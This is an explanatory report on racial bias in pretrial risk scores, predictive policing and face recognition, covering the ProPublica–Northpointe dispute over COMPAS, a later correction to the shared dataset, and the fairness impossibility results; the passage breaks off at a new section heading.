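# Are Automated Systems Automating Racism? The Evidence from Risk Scores, Predictive Policing and Face Recognition

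## The tools, the terms and the question

Courts and police forces use software to help decide whom to detain, where to patrol and whom to suspect. A judge may see a score estimating how likely a defendant is to miss court. A patrol officer may get a map of the blocks where a burglary is most likely that night, and a detective may run a blurry photograph through a database of mugshots. Critics say these tools automate racism by turning the unequal policing of the past into scores and forecasts that look neutral. Defenders answer that judges and sergeants would otherwise rely on hunches, and that the software makes fewer errors, or discriminates less, than they do. Both sides use "racist" and "biased" to mean several different things, and evidence that settles whether a tool is biased in one sense may not settle whether it is biased in another.

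### What goes in, what comes out and who acts

A pretrial risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely an arrested person is to miss court, or to be arrested again, if a judge releases them before trial. One prominent example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide, according to *Implementing the PSA* from APPR, a project that helps courts adopt the tool. Its nine factors cover age, the current offense, other charges pending at the time of arrest, and past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. Each factor carries a published number of points. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for any new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Age counts toward the new-arrest score but not the missed-court score. The judge then consults a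 local chart that matches scores to conditions of release, but doesn't have to follow it.

COMPAS, a commercial product made by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores people from 1 to 10. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes its pretrial scale as a weighted sum of eight inputs: pending charges, the type of offense, past jail terms, missed court dates, arrests during earlier pretrial release, drug history, employment, and time in the current neighborhood. The arrests count even if they didn't lead to a conviction. Northpointe derived the scale from the records of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, and shares the weights only with licensed users and stakeholders. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Equivant said that most of the 137 pieces of information some accounts describe COMPAS as using concern a person's needs and play no part in the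 risk score.

A risk score is usually a weighted sum that a clerk could work out on paper, given the weights. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts and AI, that most instruments now in use rely on old-fashioned statistics of this kind. The one real-world exception they found, at Pennsylvania's parole board, uses more advanced machine learning. They also note that risk instruments do not take race as an input.

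A formula that omits race can still use information that correlates with it. Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, so a formula that adds points for youth adds them more often to Black defendants. Counting prior arrests can have the same effect. If officers stop and search one group more than another for the same conduct, its members collect longer records, and a formula that adds points for arrests will give them higher scores. This is why the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) says that an unbiased tool must omit race, perform similarly across racial groups, and avoid factors that track race so closely that they serve as proxies for it.

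Removing every factor that correlates with race would not obviously solve the problem, though, because those factors may also predict the outcome. Leaving a factor out can also do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women typically commit fewer later violent crimes than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores sex overstates the risk that women pose.

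"Predictive policing" has no agreed definition, as the planners of a workshop acknowledged in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), but it centers on software that uses past records to forecast where crime will occur (place-based) or who will be involved (person-based). PredPol, an early place-based product, adapted its mathematics from the study of earthquakes, on the theory that one burglary raises the risk of more nearby. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime programs, the software used the date, time, place and type of each past crime. It produced a map of boxes, 150 meters on a side, where it estimated the risk was highest. Departments generally produced a new map for each shift and sent officers to the boxes, and any new crimes the officers discovered there were added to the data. This can create a feedback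 loop, in which predictions influence where police go and what police then record influences the next predictions.

The predictions depend heavily on which records a department uses. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told a National Academies workshop that the earthquake-inspired tool used calls and incident reports but not arrests (*Place-Based Predictive Policing*, 2025). A map built from arrests would reflect where officers make them, while one built from calls would reflect who calls the police. PredPol later took the name Geolitica, and slides from the same workshop list it as winding down in 2024. Other products added the season, the day of the week and sporting events, or physical features such as gas stations that stay open late.

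Person-based forecasts are rarer. Chicago's version, which ended in 2019, gave people with arrest records a score from 0 to 500 for their chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or shooter. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* names eight inputs, including age at the latest arrest, gang affiliation, past narcotics arrests and the number of times the person had been shot. Race and sex were not among them. Officers had wide discretion over how to use the information, and the same score could lead to a visit offering help or one threatening prosecution.

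Face recognition software measures how alike two faces are rather than making a forecast, so the error to fear is misidentification. NIST, the US standards agency, separates two tasks. One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a traveler's face unlocks a passport gate. One-to-many matching searches for an unknown face in a stored set of photographs, called a gallery, and can return a list of candidates for a person to examine. Police may run such a search on a stored image after a crime (retrospective face recognition) or scan passers-by against a watchlist (live face recognition). The *Live Facial Recognition* page of the Metropolitan Police, London's police force, describes the live version as a real-time aid for locating people whom officers are seeking. Nobody enters race as an input, but it is visible in the picture, so a system can work less well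 on some faces than on others even without using any record of past policing.

### Three claims inside one phrase

"Automating racism" can mean at least three testable claims. Unequal error is the claim that a tool makes more mistakes, or more harmful ones, about one racial group than another. Inherited bias is the claim that a tool perpetuates past discrimination because its developers built it from records shaped by that discrimination. Added disparity is the claim that outcomes become more unequal with the tool than they would be without it. Common usage doesn't distinguish between these claims. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for instance, defines algorithmic bias as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes".

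An invented county shows how they can differ. Its court handles 100 defendants from each of two racial groups, A and B. A tool flags the people it predicts will miss court, and the judge detains everyone it flags.

Suppose first that 20 people in each group would miss court if released, and that past discrimination has not affected the records. But the developer built the tool in a place where few B people live, and it works badly for them. It flags 20 people in each group, of whom 18 in A but only 10 in B would have missed court. Counting the people it wrongly flags and those it overlooks, the tool makes 4 mistakes about A and 20 about B. Before the county had the tool, the judge also detained 20 people from each group. In this county, the claim of unequal error is true and the other two claims are false.

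In another version of the county, the tool makes no errors, but landlords kept B people out of the districts near the courthouse for decades. As a result, 30 people from B would miss court, against 10 from A, and the tool flags exactly those people. The judge, working alone, had detained 40 people from B and 10 from A. The claim of inherited bias is true here, because past housing discrimination now leads to detention. Yet the tool makes no errors, and the gap in detention has shrunk from 30 people to 20.

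Finally, suppose there are no landlords and B is simply a younger group whose members forget more court dates, so the numbers are again 30 and 10. This time the judge had been detaining 20 people from each group. The faultless tool creates a gap of 20 people where there was none. Only added disparity is true in this case.

That last claim is always a comparison with what people would otherwise do. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist and former police officer, made this point about patrols at the National Academies workshop. Sergeants were already sending extra officers to areas they thought crime-prone, he said, so "the comparison point is not no policing."

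### Disparity, discrimination and intent

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Discrimination is different treatment of people who are alike in the relevant respect. In the invented county, each occurs without the other. Where B people are merely younger, the court detains more of them, but it gives the same treatment to an A defendant and a B defendant who would both miss court. Where the tool fits B people badly, the court detains equal numbers from each group, but 10 of the B people in jail would have turned up for their hearings, compared with 2 of the A people.

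A rule can discriminate by race without mentioning it. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes two forms of discrimination: treating people worse because of their race, and treating them on the basis of some other, inadequately justified factor in a way that disadvantages a racial group. The second form matters most for software that doesn't use race as an input, and the hard part is deciding whether a factor is adequately justified. For example, whether a missed court date three years ago justifies a night in jail is a moral and legal question. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

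American law also distinguishes intent from effect, which Corbett-Davies and Goel trace through two Supreme Court cases. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Constitution forbids government agents to act with a discriminatory purpose. *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out most Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with the work and held the rule illegal for its effect, whatever the company had intended. But that standard comes mainly from statutes covering particular fields, such as jobs and housing, and it forbids only unjustified gaps. A scoring formula could therefore do things many people would call racist without anyone acting with the purpose the Constitution forbids. Claims of unequal error, inherited bias and added disparity all concern effects, and intent is seldom in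 dispute with these tools because many officials adopt them partly to reduce bias.

Some objections fall outside all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry covers non-comparative complaints as well as comparative ones. A defendant who cannot find out how a secret formula produced their score has a non-comparative complaint, because it holds even if every other defendant, of every race, is in the same position.

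### Counting mistakes

Suppose another imaginary court rates 100 people in each of two groups as high or low risk, releases them all, and tracks whom the police rearrest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 30 | 15 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 20 | 10 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 10 | 15 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is how often the recorded outcome occurs in a group, which is 40 percent in A (30 plus 10) and 30 percent in B. The outcome label is the recorded event that the tool predicts. Here it is rearrest, an imperfect proxy for crime.

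The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. In A, the tool flagged 20 of the 60 people who stayed free of arrest (33 percent). In B, it flagged 10 of 70 (14 percent). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag, which is 10 of 40 in A (25 percent) and 15 of 30 in B (50 percent). Both differences disadvantage A, because the tool more often flags its members who are not arrested and less often misses those who are.

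Calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. This score is calibrated, because in both groups 60 percent of the people marked high risk were rearrested (30 of 50 in A and 15 of 25 in B), as were 20 percent of those marked low risk. The same table can therefore be used to argue that the score is biased or that it isn't, which is roughly how the news organization ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS reached opposite conclusions about COMPAS.

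The threshold is the score above which a tool flags a person. When a tool scores people from 1 to 10, someone has to choose the threshold. A lower one flags more of the people who will be rearrested, but also more of those who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call that choice normative rather than empirical. In face recognition, the same terms describe matches between photographs. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and the threshold is the degree of similarity at which the software reports a match.

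### Kinds of evidence

A tool can predict well without predicting better than a judge, and it can predict better than a judge without changing what judges do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi insist on keeping those questions apart, and researchers have needed different methods to get at them:

- Audits compare scores with what people later did. They can reveal unequal error, but only among people whom judges released, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done outside.
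- Mathematical proofs establish which measures of fairness a score can satisfy together. They give no guidance on which measure should yield.
- Comparisons with judges test whether a formula would have chosen better than the person on the bench. The answer is partly hypothetical, since judges weigh more than risk and may overrule a tool.
- Field trials supply a score or forecast in some cases, chosen at random, and withhold it in others. They offer the most direct test of added disparity, for one tool in one place.
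- Simulations run a forecasting formula on real or made-up crime records. They can demonstrate that a feedback loop is possible and how it would work, while leaving open whether any city has had one.
- Laboratory tests run face recognition on photographs of people whose identities the testers already know. They measure error by race precisely, under conditions that may be kinder than a still from a shop camera.
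- Records of police use, such as search logs and court files, document what happened to actual people. Without a full count of searches and their results, they cannot yield an error rate.

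## Checking risk scores against later arrests

Few audits published in the United States before 2016 compared how well a risk score worked for different racial groups. Sarah Desmarais, a psychologist, and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American tools in 2013 and found that most had only one or two validation studies, often by the people who had built the tools. Desmarais could find no substantial body of work on racial bias, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

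### ProPublica's audit in Broward County

ProPublica's reporters then audited COMPAS themselves. Their 2016 article, *Machine Bias*, reported that the software wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was large, used COMPAS in decisions about pretrial release, and had to hand over its records under the state's open-records laws. The sheriff's office released scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, and the reporters kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial. They then matched names and birth dates to the county's criminal records through April 1, 2016. The matches were wrong in about 4 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. A person counted as a recidivist if a new offense led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not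 count.

Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica needed a single threshold to count mistakes, so it grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk." It chose this threshold because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, supervising agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

The main count covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. Among Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 had a higher-risk score, a false positive rate of 45 percent. The rate for white defendants was 23 percent (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who had a new arrest, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low COMPAS score. The separate score for violent crime had a similar gap in false positives (38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants),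 and it was a much weaker predictor. Only 20 percent of the people rated medium or high on that score had a new arrest for a violent offense.

ProPublica also examined whether other differences between defendants could explain the higher scores. It used logistic regression on data from 6,172 people to estimate how the odds of a medium or high score changed with race, sex, age, number of prior offenses, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was arrested again within two years. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, and 77 percent more likely on the violence scale.

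An example calculated from the model's coefficients illustrates the 45 percent. A white man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no later arrest had about an 18 percent chance of a medium or high score. A Black man with the same profile had about a 26 percent chance. Criminal record, age and later arrests, as ProPublica measured them, therefore do not account for the whole gap. This doesn't establish that COMPAS scores are higher because of race itself, since the score draws on survey answers that the regression left out.

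### The replies

Northpointe used the same counts but measured how often people with a given label were arrested again, which is closer to calibration. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again, so the label was wrong slightly more often about white people. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was similar. ProPublica's counts imply that COMPAS classified 64 percent of Black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants correctly.

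The company's measure is useful to a judge, who sees the label and has to guess whether the defendant will be rearrested. A defendant who will not be rearrested has more reason to care about ProPublica's measure, which gives the chance of being labeled higher risk anyway. For Black defendants in Broward, that chance was close to one in two. Chouldechova and others have proved that when the groups' rearrest rates differ, no realistic score can treat the groups equally on both measures.

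The harshest reply came from Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, two criminal justice researchers and a federal courts official. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* called ProPublica's study "poorly executed" and suggested that the reporters should have asked a criminologist. Some of their objections are stronger than others. They object that Northpointe designed its recidivism scales for people on probation, and that COMPAS has a different scale for people awaiting trial. But Broward gave the recidivism scales to people awaiting trial, so ProPublica was testing the tool as the county used it. They also object to grouping medium scores with high ones. But ProPublica had also tried counting only high scores, and the ratio of Black to white false positive rates grew to about three to one (16 percent to 5 percent).

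ProPublica's critics have a stronger case against a third result. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS separated high-risk from low-risk people less sharply among Black defendants. High scorers were 3.61 times as likely as low scorers to be recidivists among white defendants, and 2.99 times as likely among Black defendants. Even if COMPAS worked identically for both groups, a difference that large would occur by chance almost 6 percent of the time. That is weak evidence in a sample of more than 10,000 people, where even trivial differences tend to be statistically significant.

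Flores and colleagues mainly object that ProPublica was not testing for bias. Under the standards psychologists have published for judging school and employment tests, a gap in average scores is not proof of bias, since the groups may really differ in whatever the test predicts. On this view, an unbiased test is calibrated and predicts about as well for one group as for another. Flores and colleagues checked both conditions on 5,278 of ProPublica's Black and white defendants.

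### AUC, and what it misses

They measured the strength of prediction with the AUC, or area under the curve, the accuracy measure used in most of this literature. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose that three people with a new arrest had scores of 8, 6 and 3, and two people without one had scores of 4 and 2. Pairing each person who was arrested with each person who was not gives six pairs. The arrested person has the higher score in five of them (the exception is the 3 against the 4), so the AUC is five-sixths, or 0.83. Calculating the AUC does not require choosing a threshold, and the result does not depend on how common arrests are, so it is convenient for comparing groups with different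 base rates.

The cutoffs for a good AUC are conventions. Flores and colleagues treat 0.56 as a small effect, 0.64 as medium and 0.71 as large. Northpointe's own validation study, which ProPublica quotes, uses a stricter scale, describing 0.70 and above as satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 as low to moderate.

In Broward the AUC was nearly equal for Black defendants (0.70) and white defendants (0.69). But equal AUCs don't show that a tool is fair, because adding the same number of points to every score in a group doesn't change that group's AUC. In the example, adding two points to all five scores leaves the AUC at 0.83. If a tool added two points to the score of every Black defendant and nobody else, the AUC within each group would not change, but many more Black defendants would cross the threshold.

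The other condition, calibration, can reveal such a penalty. If COMPAS inflated the scores of Black defendants, those with a given score should have had fewer new arrests than white defendants with the same score. Instead, they were slightly more likely to have a new arrest. Among people with low scores, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. For medium scores the figures were 56 and 53 percent, and for high scores 75 and 73. In a regression by Flores and colleagues that included age and sex but not the COMPAS score, Black defendants had almost 50 percent higher odds of a new arrest than white defendants. Adding the score reduced the difference to 9 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

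By the psychologists' definition, COMPAS passed, at least when reoffending is measured by arrests. Flores and colleagues dismissed ProPublica's false positive rates without recalculating them, arguing that a score which states a probability cannot be "wrong" about any one person. That argument is hard to accept in full, because a court must still make a yes-or-no decision about whether to detain someone. They also said that they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing, and that their result might not apply to other tools or places.

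### The mistake in the file

Both sides had been using faulty data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed the problem by plotting the dates when people in the file received their scores. To follow everyone for a full two years, ProPublica should have included only people scored by April 1, 2014, because its criminal records ended on April 1, 2016.

ProPublica's rule, however, kept anyone with two years of records *or* a new arrest within two years. If the county scored two people in October 2014 and the police arrested only one of them that December, that person stayed in the file, while the one with no new arrest dropped out. The file included 998 people scored after the cutoff, all of whom had a new arrest. Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent.

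| | Black, original file | White, original file | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | little changed | little changed |
| New arrest among those with medium or high scores | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| New arrest among those with low scores | 35% | 29% | 27% | 22% |

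The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and ProPublica had handled those people correctly. The false negative rates barely change, because 62 percent of the 998 extra recidivists had medium or high scores, compared with 63 percent of the other recidivists.

ProPublica's best-known finding, the gap in false positives, therefore still holds after its data error is corrected. But the correction lowers COMPAS's performance on Northpointe's favored measure, the share of people labeled higher-risk who are arrested again. That share depends on how common new arrests are, and ProPublica's file had overstated them. In the corrected data, about half of all people with a higher-risk score had no new arrest in the next two years, as did slightly more than half of white defendants with that score. The racial difference on this measure also grew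 slightly, from about 4 percentage points to about 6.

Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the problem, and both published recidivism rates that were too high. The problem also spread well beyond this dispute, because ProPublica had made its data public and most people who used the data took it as it was. Barenstein describes the file as perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness.

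### Other tools in other places

ProPublica examined one product, COMPAS, in one county, Broward, but an earlier study had also found a racial gap in false positives with a different commercial tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. In that smaller 2006 study, from which ProPublica borrowed its method of counting errors, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army looked at 532 men in a work-release program. The tool had wrongly classed 42.7 percent of the African American men as high risk, against 27.7 percent of the white men and 25 percent of the Hispanic men.

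*Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) used the psychologists' approach in a much larger study. It tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. The assessment has 15 items worth up to 18 points, and criminal history accounts for half of those points. Lowenkamp had helped to build it. The researchers paired each of 16,537 Black offenders with a white offender of the same sex, similar age and the same type of offense, and followed everyone for at least a year. They gave most weight to arrests for violence because they reasoned that police have less discretion over a robbery than over drug possession, and so less room for biased enforcement.

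The score predicted violent arrests somewhat better for white offenders (AUC 0.75) than for Black offenders (0.72), but the difference did not pass the study's strict test of significance. A similar gap for arrests of any kind (0.74 against 0.71) did. A given score corresponded to nearly the same arrest rate in both groups. In the moderate category, for example, 16 percent of Black offenders and 14 percent of white offenders had a violent arrest. Here, as in Broward, the rate was slightly higher for Black offenders, whereas a score that penalized them would make it lower.

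Black offenders still had higher scores, averaging 7.4 points to 6.2. Criminal history accounted for two-thirds of the difference, and employment and education for most of the rest. Probation officers would see a larger gap than the paired samples show, because Black offenders in the federal data were younger and more often male, and young men tend to score higher. Without the pairing, the gap was 1.9 points instead of 1.1.

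Skeem and Lowenkamp considered whether biased past arrests might simply be predicting biased future arrests, and rejected that explanation. The parts of the score unrelated to criminal history, such as work and drug problems, improved the prediction for both groups, and similar tools also predict offending that people report themselves. This is decent evidence that the score reflects more than police attention, but arrests could still exaggerate the difference between the groups. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in the other, a score can rank people well within each group and look well calibrated while overstating the real difference between the groups.

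*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that AUCs in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so COMPAS in Broward was fairly typical. Where the studies allowed a comparison, the tools usually predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups. In three comparisons they predicted notably worse for defendants of color, though still at a level the reviewers call fair to good. The reviewers also objected that calls to abolish risk tools rely so heavily on ProPublica's study of one tool in one county and on another study that found COMPAS no better than lay people at predicting recidivism.

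Few validation studies report calibration, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, and many rely on the AUC alone. A tool can have about the same AUC for each group and still score everyone in one group too high by the same amount. Skeem and Lowenkamp checked for this, as did Flores and colleagues, but many other studies did not.

Newer local studies suggest that a tool's performance elsewhere is a poor guide to its performance in a particular county. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that in this South Dakota county, the PSA's missed-court score did not distinguish people at higher risk of missing court from those at lower risk. Its new-arrest score did better, with "fair" validity. Both scores predicted less well for Native American people than for white people.

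*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, by Severson and Ferguson, followed 22,387 felony cases in the New Mexico county from July 2017 to June 2023. The assessment's AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. It predicted missed court dates and new arrests with similar accuracy across racial groups, but its flag for new violent crime performed poorly for Black defendants. Lowder, Diaz and colleagues (2022) found that Indiana's own pretrial tool was also weaker for Black defendants.

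### Why audits cannot measure added disparity

This kind of audit can show that a tool makes more errors for one group than another, provided the auditor specifies which kind of error. In Broward, the gap in false positives was large, and it remained when ProPublica changed the threshold and when Barenstein corrected the data. In Pennington County and Indiana, the problem was instead that the tool was worse at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk people in one group than in another. All of these findings use recorded arrests or missed court dates to judge whether predictions were right, and pretrial outcomes exist only for people whom a judge released.

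An audit also cannot measure added disparity, because it has no data on what judges would have done without the tool. Suppose Broward's judges had jailed everyone with a medium or high score. Among defendants who would not have been arrested again, they would have jailed 45 percent of those who were Black and 23 percent of those who were white, a gap of 22 points. ProPublica's data cannot show whether this gap would have been larger or smaller without COMPAS. If the same judges would have jailed 60 and 25 percent of these defendants without it, the tool narrowed the gap from 35 points. If they would have jailed 30 and 20 percent, it widened the gap from 10 points.

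Barenstein notes that it is unclear how much Broward's judges relied on the scores when they set bail. ProPublica's reporters found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but acknowledged that this could have many causes besides the score. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021), a defense of the tools, reports this acknowledgment and argues that critics have never produced the comparison their claim requires, which is with similar defendants whose judges had no score to look at. Lowder and colleagues made this comparison in Indiana, matching 2,570 defendants who had received scores with two groups who had not, so that they could study release decisions separately from the tool's accuracy.

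Even a score with no predictive bias can have a disparate impact, Chouldechova writes, depending on how and where a court uses it. The federal score came close to passing every test that Skeem and Lowenkamp set, yet Black offenders averaged almost two points more on it. That gap sends more help to Black offenders if a probation office uses the score to decide who gets help finding work, but it would keep more of them in prison if a court used the score to decide who stays there. Lowenkamp advises against using the score for sentencing or release until someone has studied its effects in those settings.

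## Why a score cannot pass every test of fairness

When two groups have different base rates, no realistic score can pass both ProPublica's test of COMPAS (equal false positive rates) and Northpointe's (equally reliable labels). This follows from arithmetic and does not depend on how COMPAS works.

### The identity behind the COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova showed how four numbers depend on one another when a tool flags some members of a group: the base rate (p), the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome.

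Take a group of N people. Of these, pN will have a new arrest, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. Since a share PPV of all flags is correct, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

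Suppose a tool works equally well for two groups in that its flags are right 60 percent of the time (PPV = 0.6) and it misses 40 percent of future arrests (FNR = 0.4) in both. Only the base rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| New arrest | 50 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
| No new arrest | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

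A person in A who will stay free of arrest is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person in B. Removing that gap makes something else unequal. If flags stay 60 percent reliable in both groups, the tool can lower A's false positive rate to 17 percent only by missing 74 percent of A's future arrests instead of 40 percent. Chouldechova found that a similar change in Broward County would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70 percent. Alternatively, flags can be less reliable in one group than in the other. If both error rates were 40 percent in both groups, the tool would wrongly flag 28 people in B, and a flag there would be right only 39 percent of the time. Chouldechova thinks that letting reliability differ may be the best choice in some cases, because small differences in reliability allow a wide range of error rates.

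Because recorded rearrest rates in Broward differed by race, the identity guarantees that at least one measure of fairness differed too, but it doesn't determine which one or by how much.

### A theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability, which removes the need to pick a threshold. They considered three conditions:

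- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30 percent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal false positive and false negative rates from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

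The proof needs little more than addition. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who will have the outcome. (Ten people with a score of 0.3 contribute 3 to the total, and on average three of them have a new arrest.) Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Averaging over the whole group then gives (1 − p)x + py = p, or

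x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. But if y is 0.6, x has to be 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 50 percent and about 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 30 percent. The two values of x are equal only when y is 1 and x is 0, that is, when everyone who will have the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. A court could then always meet them by giving everyone the same score, which would be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to probabilities that a judge estimates without software.

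This result settles one part of the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things, and no redesign could have equalized both measures while recorded rearrest rates differed between groups and prediction was imperfect. The result leaves open whether those recorded rates reflect actual reoffending. It also leaves open which measure a court should care about, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation on that question.

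### The case for one threshold

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, gave reasons to apply the same threshold to everyone, which usually leaves groups with different error rates, but they did not say which policy is best in any given situation. A year later, Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that a single threshold is often the better choice. They hold that a group's error rate is a poor sign of discrimination because it depends on how risk is spread across the group as well as on the standard the court applies.

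A court that knew every defendant's true risk of a new arrest, and jailed anyone whose risk was above 50 percent, could still have different error rates for two groups with the same base rate. In a hypothetical group C, 50 people have a 10 percent risk and 50 have a 70 percent risk. In group D, 50 people have a 20 percent risk and 50 have a 60 percent risk. The base rate is 40 percent in both groups, and the court jails 50 people from each. In each group, 60 people would have had no new arrest. The court jails 15 of them in C and 20 in D, so the false positive rates are 25 and 33 percent.

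Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. On this view, discrimination depends on where the threshold (the margin) lies for each group, but an error rate averages over everyone beyond it.

False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose prosecutors start charging minor drug offenses that mostly involve members of group A. If this brings in 50 more low-risk people, and the court releases them all and none is arrested again, A's false positive rate falls from 20 in 50 to 20 in 100. The rate has halved, although the court jails as many people as before and 50 more now face charges. Corbett-Davies and Goel also made risk estimates less accurate for Black defendants in the Broward data, by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all their average risk. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the rate for white defendants only when the estimates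 were barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.57. By then, the Black defendants above the threshold were no longer the riskiest ones.

Their alternative is to decide what level of risk justifies jail and apply it to everybody. For example, if preventing a violent crime does twice as much good as detaining one person does harm, the court should detain people with at least a 50 percent chance of committing one. For any given number of people in jail, a single threshold prevents the most crime if the risk estimates are accurate.

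Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of departing from a single threshold. They used the records of 3,377 Broward defendants to build their own score for violent rearrest, leaving out race, and simulated jailing the riskiest 30 percent. Under a single threshold, 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants would be jailed. Among defendants with no later arrest for violence, the figures were 32 percent for Black defendants and 14 percent for white defendants. Equalizing these false positive rates while jailing the same number of people required a different threshold for each race. This raised the estimated amount of violent crime by released defendants by 7 percent, and 14 percent of the people in jail were low-risk defendants who would have been released under the single threshold.

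With separate thresholds, a court might release a Black defendant and jail an equally risky white one. American courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that separate thresholds could also leave Black communities worse off. They reason that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the harm from releasing high-risk defendants falls largely on those defendants' own communities.

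The case for a single threshold is strong when the risk estimates are good and jail does about the same harm to everyone. Its proponents acknowledge that both conditions can fail. Jailing a parent who is a child's only caregiver does more damage than jailing someone without children. Jailing Black defendants may also do more social damage than jailing white ones, which could justify separate thresholds.

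Calibration also does not guarantee that the estimates are good. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a hypothetical official who wants to free every white defendant. Black and white defendants both reoffend 20 percent of the time, and the official jails anyone with a risk above 30 percent. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but he jails only Black defendants. The researchers found no evidence that anyone has done this deliberately, but a developer who carelessly omits useful information could produce the same effect. To defend COMPAS, Northpointe therefore needed both calibration and some assurance that the score made good use of the available facts about both groups.

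### Who bears the error

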